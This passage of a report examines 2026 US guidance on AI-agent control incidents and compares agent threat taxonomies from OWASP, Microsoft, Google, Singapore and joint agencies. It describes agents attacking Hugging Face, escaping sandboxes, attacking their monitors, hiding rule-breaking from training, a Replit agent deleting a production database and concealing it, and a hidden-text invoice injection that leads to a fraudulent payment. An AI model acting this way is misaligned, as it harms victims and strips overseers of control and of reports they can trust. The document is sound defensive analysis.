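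In the Hugging Face attack, some of the 700 agents may have joined because other agents' messages suggested it. Those messages would have come from neither the operator nor an obvious adversary. The definition still applies because it covers "one or more" agents, so investigators can treat the whole group as the source.

The NSA's press release defines the term more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. That wording would cover the hijacked email assistant, because its user never wanted the files sent, but might not cover an agent that escaped from its sandbox and changed nothing outside it. The definition in the document itself is the better one for counting incidents or writing contracts.

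### Who is meant to follow it

The document is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though the agencies say it "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. CISA describes a narrower audience and, according to The Vanguard USA, singles out unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. But the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices. Many of them would be of little use to an ordinary company, which can't preserve a supplier's model weights or decide whether to restart a training run, so the May guidance is a better place for it to start.

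The Mitiga executive mainly complains that the document neglects the victims. None of the affected organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's primary audience. He is right that the agencies wrote for the laboratories, but they also tell the laboratories to notify affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI, which learned of its agents' role after Hugging Face announced the attack.

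He also notes that the monitoring practices cover the model, its harness, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. This is a serious gap. If a company's agent uses a valid login to change customer records at an outside software service, the evidence is in that service's logs, not on the company's network. Mitiga sells security products, but NIST's project on agent identity started from much the same concern.

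### The five stages

The ten practices follow the order in which an organisation would deal with an incident. The last column is based on both the document and the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Stage | Practices | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; organisational readiness | Narrow access, isolated environments, restricted network connections, a quick way to stop agents, drills, outside auditors |
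| Detect | Monitoring; protection of the monitors | Watching several layers of the system and keeping agents away from the monitors and logs |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Preserving models and records, stopping the affected agents, pausing similar ones |
| Recover | Verified containment | Rebuilding from clean copies, testing the controls, recording the risk that remains |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Sharing what happened and why |

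Most of this is ordinary incident response, and the agencies based it on NIST's existing guide, SP 800-61. The newer parts concern an agent's ability to interfere with its own supervision. For instance, the agencies advise developers to assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

#### Can AI systems supervise the agents?

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that companies depend on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because of the scale and speed at which agents work. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, but one person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to review them.

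Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models, but the passage he quotes is about who should test the controls beforehand. The agencies want both people and AI systems to do this testing, and allow AI testers only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. For the response stage, they want people to verify the key facts and a model from a different family to cross-check them, which better supports Johnson's reading. The practices therefore accept automated monitoring but don't leave the final judgment to it.

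#### Restarting after an incident

Before agents resume work, the developer should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded sequence of actions. This is a useful minimum, but agents may act differently on the next run, so a control that recognises the recorded sequence could still miss a variation of it.

In their advice on "training-safe recovery", the agencies call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce rule-breaking nor make it harder to detect later. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well and discourages behaviour that scores badly. Suppose that 100 agents in a training run break the rules, and the monitor catches 80 of them. If the developer simply penalises those 80, training discourages the kinds of rule-breaking that the monitor can see and does nothing about the other 20. The next run may show almost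 no incidents even though the hidden ones are as common as before. Training-safe recovery is difficult because a developer can't easily tell whether a model has stopped breaking the rules or is just no longer being caught.

The decision to resume also rests with senior leaders, who should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts or restarts. This makes it harder for a company to blame an incident on a junior engineer's settings.

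### Reporting

The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were only a step toward the final target. It should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' incident responders, because the victims' own logs may show only requests from an unfamiliar address.

Delay can make a notification much less useful. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive. When OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, an organisation with that policy would have had six days left before its records of the breach began to disappear. After Google's four-month delay, the records would have been gone for about a month.

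Apart from any reports the law requires, voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it compromised. Other developers would need this information because the behaviour that led an agent to exploit a flawed login page may also appear in their models, even after the victim has repaired the page.

The agencies recommend sharing details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the decision largely to the company.

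#### Doubts about voluntary reports

The agencies say that the field is changing quickly and that new technical solutions will keep changing the details, which is a reason to avoid fixed rules. NIST also suggests that the practices could strengthen public confidence in AI development, ExecutiveGov reports. There is another argument for making the reporting of near-misses voluntary. A company that expects punishment has reason to decide that an event wasn't a near-miss, and nobody outside could contradict it. Companies do sometimes come forward with embarrassing cases, as when Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

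However, a company can only report what it has noticed, and Anthropic's fabricated police tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Better monitoring would have helped in that case, but a legal duty to report wouldn't have.

It's also unclear how independent the checks on these reports would be. The agencies recommend outside auditors but let the developer choose them. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it, and non-disclosure agreements restrict what its researchers may say about parts of the work, Painter told the senators. They are allowed to publish some findings, such as those on potentially catastrophic risks. Critics quoted by Johnson ask why the companies use a few little-known non-profits instead of established incident response firms, though a large security firm that wants repeat business from OpenAI would also have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

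Companies may also be reluctant to submit reports because of who might read them. After the Associated Press's story about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House, a developer may wonder whether political staff will read about a near-miss it described in confidence to technical specialists.

Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They also warn that keeping models, logs and rejected tool calls as evidence may conflict with privacy rules that require a company to delete data it no longer needs, and say lawyers should settle the question before an incident.

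### What Washington asked for next

The White House had already used stronger language in early October, when its new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, Hoefer reports. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. NIST published its voluntary practices the next day, within two weeks of the White House's demand. The task force's announcement isn't a statute, so its practical effect depends on the process Michael designs and on how much the companies want to stay on good terms with the administration.

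On 13 October, three days before the practices appeared, senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for measurable federal standards for the places where companies train and test agents. CyberScoop reports that they also want CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to test models themselves, with help from universities and other qualified evaluators. Such testing would answer the objection that companies choose their own examiners. CAISSI would need far more staff to do it, and the senators also ask for additional experts.

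A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This would have greatly sped up reporting by a company that knew about a breach and waited for weeks. It would do less about late discovery if the 72 hours start only when the company finds out. Depending on how the bill defines a security incident, it might also not cover cases like the visa applications, in which an agent misused a website without breaking into it.

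NIST is continuing its voluntary approach. More than 400 people attended its May workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agency now plans to update SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would matter most for control incidents, but NIST hasn't committed to it. NIST also wants to form a group of practitioners to exchange lessons, and to examine what AI systems should log. Workshop participants had warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond.

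### Responses in Australia and Britain

Australian and British agencies responded to the summer's incidents sooner than American agencies did, but their advice was for organisations that use agents. Australia published its advice on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Britain published interim advice in August.

This advice would have done little to help Services Australia, which wasn't running the agent that got into its Medicare portal. Such an organisation has to defend against an outside agent much as it would against a human intruder, by fixing known flaws, restricting access and watching its logs. It also depends on the developer to notice the breach and warn it in time, and the four developers in these cases are all American companies.

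## How official threat categories compare with OWASP's and vendors' lists

Harm from an agent that nobody has hijacked, as in the incidents of 2026, falls under uncompromised models in CAISI's request for information, behaviour risks in the six agencies' guidance and "rogue agents" in OWASP's list. An organisation assessing an agent has at least six such lists to choose from. The lists cover most of the same threats, partly because the same people worked on several of them, but group them differently, which can change what an operator does first.

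### The lists from outside government

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its first guide to agents, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, appeared in February 2025 and described 15 threats. Readers answer questions about their agent, such as whether it stores memories or works with other agents, and each "yes" adds threats to consider.

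In December 2025 OWASP followed it with the shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* briefly defines the entries. The examples below are from *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's two leaders.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes the agent's aim | An email gets Microsoft's Copilot to send out a conversation with its attachments |
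| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Told to "clean old items", an agent deletes valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses or leaks access rights | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, which makes private code public |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or compromised | A tool's reply suggests "follow-up" steps, and the agent takes them |
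| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early agent, runs a script recommended by a web page |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information influences later work | Planted text alters what Google's Gemini remembers for weeks |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or resends messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives the others' instructions |
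| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads from agent to agent | A false alarm makes defensive agents shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called safe |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose | A coding agent on the Replit platform deletes a production database and hides it |

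Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems in April 2025. It classifies more than 20 failure modes as security or safety failures, and as new or existing. For example, prompt injection through outside data is an existing security failure because it also affects systems that aren't agents. An attacker inserting a malicious agent into a group of agents is a new security failure. The taxonomy also covers problems that security lists usually leave out, such as users growing attached to an agent or an organisation losing knowledge because agents do the work.

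*An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) is closer to a design policy than a catalogue. It lists only two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Its three principles are that agents should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and planning that people can observe.

The six agencies also recommend ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. This helps investigators reconstruct an attack but is less useful for harm that no attacker caused, so the comparison below leaves ATLAS out.

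### Eleven threats on six lists

In the table, "category" means that a list has a heading or numbered entry mainly about the threat. "Mention" means that a wider heading includes it, or that a listed question, capability, principle or control deals with it. "Absent" means that no heading or listed item deals with it, even if the text touches on it.

| Threat | US request for information | Singapore's addendum | Joint guidance | OWASP Top 10 for agents | Microsoft | Google |
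|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hijacking | Category | Mention | Category | Category | Category | Mention |
| Tool misuse | Mention | Mention | Category | Category | Mention | Mention |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Mention | Mention | Category | Category | Category | Mention |
| Supply chain | Mention | Mention | Category | Category | Category | Mention |
| Memory poisoning | Absent | Mention | Mention | Category | Category | Mention |
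| Code execution | Absent | Mention | Mention | Category | Mention | Mention |
| Inter-agent communication | Mention | Mention | Category | Category | Category | Absent |
| Cascading failure | Absent | Mention | Category | Category | Mention | Absent |
| Exploiting human trust | Absent | Absent | Absent | Category | Category | Absent |
| Uninstructed or deceptive behaviour | Category | Absent | Category | Category | Category | Mention |
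| Weak accountability | Mention | Mention | Category | Mention | Category | Mention |

Many cells involve some judgement. For example, CAISI's heading for adversarial attacks covers poisoned training data as well as planted instructions, so a stricter reader might count it as only a mention of hijacking.

OWASP does best partly because the first ten rows follow its ten entries, and other rows would have produced a different winner. NIST's request gives models with planted backdoors their own category, while OWASP's agent list covers them only as part of the supply chain. The joint guidance has a heading for the sensitive data that collects in agent systems, and disclosure of such data is one of Google's two main risks, while OWASP's agent list treats data theft as a result of other attacks. Attacks that exhaust a system's computing power had their own entry in OWASP's 2025 guide and have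 one in Microsoft's taxonomy, but they have none in the Top 10.

Singapore's and Google's columns contain no categories. Singapore's headings describe what an agent can do and what its owner should do about it. Code execution counts as a mention in Singapore's column because running code is one of the listed capabilities. Google's headings describe outcomes, and a rogue action may come from a hijacking, a misread request or a stolen identity. A team that used either document properly could find most of these threats, but only by working them out for itself.

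The row on human trust has the most surprising gap. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies rely heavily on people to approve risky actions, yet none of their risk headings covers an agent that misleads the person approving them. Their closest recommendation, in the section on performance monitoring, is that operators test whether agents can bypass safeguards, including "human-in-the-loop processes". OWASP and Microsoft both treat manipulation of the approver as a separate problem.

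The US request does not mention memory poisoning. Where CAISI refers to memory, it means the computer's memory rather than an agent's notes, and cites it as an example of the ordinary software weaknesses it wanted respondents to leave out. Its questions were still open enough for respondents to raise memory poisoning.

### What each list sorts by

CAISI sorts threats by whether the harm comes from hostile data, a model that someone has tampered with, or a model that no one has. An investigator can use these categories to decide whether to look for an attacker, but they give little information about what the agent was able to damage.

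Singapore's guidance sorts threats by capability and then by the stage of the system's life. A team can do this before anyone has discovered an attack on its product, because it already knows that the agent can move money or delete files. But the team has to think of the threats itself, and if it hasn't heard of memory poisoning, it may miss it even with "memory" on its list of components.

The five risk categories in the joint guidance correspond roughly to weaknesses in an organisation: too much access, poor design, unexpected behaviour, too many connections and unclear responsibility. Managers can assign most of these to someone. The head of access management can deal with excessive privileges, for example, but indirect prompt injection has no obvious owner. The categories overlap a good deal, however, as the case of the update agent that deleted firewall logs showed.

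OWASP sorts threats mainly by attack or vulnerability, which suits developers and testers because they can try an entry on their own agent. The list mixes attacks, such as goal hijacking, with weaknesses, such as unchecked components, and results, such as cascading failures. A tester could equally record the example in the supply chain entry as goal hijacking, because the agent follows instructions in a tool's reply.

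Microsoft's division between new and existing failures helps a security team decide where its current procedures might work, but it will become outdated quickly, because a failure that was new in April 2025 may already be routine when a company reads about it. The division between safety and security is useful for assigning work, although an agent can delete a database because of either a bad goal or a malicious instruction.

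Some terms also have different meanings in different lists. OWASP's "rogue agents" include both agents that an attacker controls and agents that go wrong without an attacker, like the Replit agent. The six agencies use the term mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, and put the others under behaviour. Google's "rogue actions" are single harmful acts by an agent that may otherwise work well. Two companies that each report having had no rogue agents could therefore be making different claims.

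### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a company lets an agent read and pay suppliers' invoices. A criminal sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with white text on a white background stating that the supplier has a new bank account and that the finance department has already checked the change. The agent pays the criminal.

| List | Where the case belongs | What it suggests doing first |
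|---|---|---|
| US request | Adversarial data, as indirect prompt injection | Nothing, because the document only asks questions. The first controls it mentions are least privilege and zero trust |
| Singapore | An agent with untrusted documents and the capability to make transactions | Trace the path from invoice to payment and limit what can happen along it |
| Joint guidance | Malicious exploitation, under behaviour risks, and a confused deputy, under privilege risks | Reduce the agent's access and require approval of payments |
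| OWASP | ASI01, with ASI02 because the agent misuses the payment tool | Treat the invoice as untrusted and check what enters the model |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection through outside data, an existing security failure | Separate outside text from instructions and control which steps may follow it |
| Google | A rogue action | Set payment limits in software outside the model and ask the user to confirm risky payments |

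The last column is based on the headings and the order of the advice, and every list goes beyond its first step. The key mitigations Sotiropoulos presents start with hardening inputs, then add strict limits on tools and approval of individual actions. A busy operator may stop at the first step. If the company only buys a filter for hidden text, the criminal can write the same instruction in visible text, as a note on payment terms.

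The starting points used by Singapore, Google and the six agencies lead more directly than OWASP's or Microsoft's to a rule that would have saved the money. Under that rule, the payment system would refuse any account that isn't in the company's supplier register, and the agent would not have permission to change the register. The rule would work whatever the invoice contained and whichever model read it. It wouldn't protect a company whose staff update the register from emails without calling the supplier, but criminals were already defrauding such companies before the companies had agents.

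Small changes to the case move it between categories:

- The agent doesn't pay at once but stores a note that the supplier's new account is genuine. Three weeks later it pays a real invoice into that account. This is memory poisoning (ASI06), and an investigator who reads only that day's input will find no planted text.
- The invoice is clean, but an attacker has tampered with the tool that converts it to text. OWASP would put this under the supply chain (ASI04) and the six agencies under third-party components.
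- The agent asks a clerk to approve the new account and reports that it has passed all checks. The clerk approves. OWASP has a nearly identical example under human trust (ASI09), in which a poisoned memory had influenced the agent's claim that the payment met company policy.
- Nobody attacks anything, and the agent pays a genuine invoice twice. For CAISI this is an uncompromised model causing harm. The joint guidance could put it under behaviour or, as a simple mistake, under accountability, which includes accuracy. It doesn't fit any of OWASP's entries well, since an agent that pays a bill twice has hardly gone rogue.

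The supplier register stops the false payment in the first three versions, provided the clerk can't override it. It doesn't stop the double payment, which needs a check for repeated invoice numbers. So a company can choose quite good controls without deciding which heading is right, as long as it looks at the payment as well as the text that led to it.

The choice of headings matters more when someone counts incidents. Suppose 100 companies fall for the invoice, and in 40 of them a clerk approved the payment. A count using OWASP's entries might show 60 goal hijacks and 40 cases of exploited trust, while a count using CAISI's sources of harm would show 100 cases of adversarial data. Both would be correct, but a reader of the OWASP count might wrongly conclude that planted instructions caused only 60 of the incidents.

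### Who borrowed from whom

CAISI's request doesn't appear to borrow from OWASP's or vendors' lists. It doesn't cite OWASP or any company, and all seven of its footnotes refer to NIST's own publications, including CAISI's hijacking tests and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It does ask respondents which existing guidelines matter most for agents.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to model threats with OWASP's generative AI project and MITRE ATLAS, which they describe as "up-to-date risk taxonomies for agentic AI systems". They later write that existing frameworks, such as ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications, concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's newer list for agents appears in the reading list at the end, and an appendix recommends a third OWASP list, the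 2025 edition of its Top 10 for ordinary web applications. An operator who searches for "the OWASP Top 10" could easily end up with the wrong one.

The wording overlaps too. The joint guidance uses "privilege compromise", "identity spoofing" and "communication poisoning", which all appear in the names of threats in OWASP's 2025 guide. The agencies trace privilege compromise to misconfiguration, inherited roles and overly broad rights, and OWASP's guide also names the first two. Some of this is common security language, and "confused deputy", which both use, is decades older than either document. But the combination is hard to explain unless the agencies borrowed from OWASP, which published first. The agencies cite no company's threat list.

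The links between people are closer still. According to Sotiropoulos, the board of experts that reviewed OWASP's work on agents includes:

- Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks;
- Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who co-wrote that taxonomy;
- Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's AI red team, which produced Microsoft's list;
- staff of Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

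Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI security and represents OWASP in NIST's AI consortium. The six agencies include that guide in their reading list, along with the British code and a European standard based on the same work. The joint guidance therefore refers readers to two documents he helped write, one from OWASP and one for the British government.

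OWASP also consulted widely on the Top 10. Sotiropoulos names NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Airbus and JPMorgan, among others. He also names "CSA", which could be Singapore's Cyber Security Agency or the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

Singapore borrowed mainly from its own government, taking its list of capabilities from GovTech. The final document lists CrowdStrike, AmChamSG and the security company Palo Alto Networks among those consulted, though this doesn't mean Singapore followed their advice. CrowdStrike and AmChamSG had both commented on the draft.

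Vendors also borrow from OWASP. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* goes through several of OWASP's entries and explains how the company's Prisma AIRS product helps with each. It says, for example, that the product can inspect retrieved data and tool descriptions for signs of poisoning (ASI06). A shared list helps buyers compare products, but vendors can also treat it as a checklist, and the company's account of its own coverage isn't a test result.

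### Does agreement between the lists confirm the threats?

Five of the six lists would count for a lot if their authors had reached the same conclusions separately. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that experts include a threat in their list 90% of the time if it is important and 30% of the time if it isn't. Before reading any list, a reader thinks a particular threat is as likely to be important as not. One list that includes it raises the probability to 75%, because inclusion is three times as likely for an important threat. Five independent lists multiply the odds by three five times:

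3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds are then 243 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. If four of the lists are copies of the fifth, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 75%.

The five lists are partly independent. Microsoft's red team and Google's engineers have their own experience of attacks from working on their own products, and the intelligence agencies see activity that they can't publish. But Microsoft's people reviewed OWASP's list, OWASP influenced the joint guidance, and all the groups had read much of the same published research on prompt injection. If the five lists are worth about two independent ones, the probability in the example is 90%, which is still high. The example's starting figures of 90% and 30% are invented, and agreement between lists is weaker evidence if experts list nearly every conceivable threat.

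Evidence beyond the lists themselves is a better guide to individual threats, and it varies a lot from one threat to another. For hijacking, it includes CAISI's tests and two public competitions. For memory poisoning, Microsoft's taxonomy includes an experiment in which an email with a planted instruction got an assistant to remember to forward certain messages to the attacker. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% once the researchers had prompted the assistant to consult its memory before answering. The experiment covered only one assistant, but it shows that the attack can work.

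Sotiropoulos's examples show the same unevenness within OWASP's own list. Four of the ten entries (goal hijacking, code execution, memory poisoning and rogue agents) have a named case. The one for goal hijacking is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot in which an email could leak the victim's data without the victim clicking anything. The examples for the other six are generic or invented. They may well describe things that have happened, as the malicious OpenClaw plug-ins show for the supply chain, but alone they show only that the attacks are plausible.

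Insecure communication between agents is the clearest example of a threat that the lists agree on without much evidence. The joint guidance, OWASP and Microsoft all have a category for it, and the usual example is an attacker who forges messages. The Hugging Face attack, the best-documented case of agents influencing one another, involved no forgery because real agents posted the messages on the unauthorised board. OWASP recommends signing messages to counter forgery, which wouldn't have helped there, but blocking the channel would have.

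Lists that agree can also overlook the same threat. The OpenID Foundation told NIST that people giving agents their own passwords was the most pressing threat. OWASP's entry on identity covers inherited and leaked credentials, and the joint guidance warns against keys that several agents share, but neither gives much prominence to employees who enter their own passwords because it's the quickest way to get an agent working. Security researchers study clever attacks more readily than bad habits, so more lists by the same kind of expert wouldn't correct the omission.

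### One list or several?

The six agencies recommend that organisations harmonise threat intelligence across industries to build "shared threat taxonomies", which they expect to improve threat modelling and the design of defences. The case for shared taxonomies is strongest for sharing information, because a bank that learns of a hijacked payment agent can only warn an insurer usefully if both mean the same thing by "hijacked". Most industry respondents to CAISI's request also preferred extending existing frameworks to adding new ones.

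OWASP keeps its own list and links it to others. Sotiropoulos calls the Top 10 a "compass", with links to OWASP's earlier threat guide, its list for language models and a separate Top 10 for the identities of programs and other non-human users. He wants real incidents to drive later editions. Linking lists is easier than creating a single official one, since nobody has to give up their own, but OWASP's links mostly lead to other OWASP documents.

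Others see advantages in variety. CrowdStrike welcomed Singapore's decision to start from capabilities, although OWASP had published its threat guide eight months before Singapore's draft. Forrester wants a dedicated framework for agents and sells advice on its own framework. Anthropic argued to CAISI against settling too early on a definition of an agent, and that argument could also apply to threat lists. A list written for agents that read email might have worked poorly for agents that operate a screen or run for days in a group of hundreds.

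Official threat categories and the lists from OWASP and vendors are mostly meant for different uses. For designing a system, several lists are better than one, because each emphasises something the others treat lightly. A team could map its agent's capabilities as Singapore suggests, use OWASP's entries to test the paths it finds, and check the joint guidance for anything nobody in the organisation is responsible for. This takes longer, and a ten-person firm will probably manage only one list. For most such firms, that should be a list of what the agent can do, because it requires no knowledge of current attacks.

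Incident reports need common terms. They could have separate fields for the source of the harm, the route, the access the agent used and the result. For the invoice, the entries would be "attacker's data", "document from outside", "right to make payments" and "$18,400 lost". Anyone could then convert the report to OWASP's or Microsoft's headings. CAISI's categories would suit the first field, because the US agencies' definition of a control incident depends on whether an adversary instructed the agent, which the label "rogue agent" alone would leave unclear.

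Someone would have to maintain any conversion between the lists, because names vary even within Sotiropoulos's slides on the OWASP list. The first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack" on one slide and "Agent Behavior Hijack" on the next. The sixth is "Memory & Context Injection" in the overview and "Memory & Context Poisoning" on its own slide. The overview is marked as a release candidate, so the differences are probably left over from drafting, and a reader would soon see that the names refer to the same entries. But a program that sorts thousands of incident reports by name would treat them as separate categories unless someone had matched them up.
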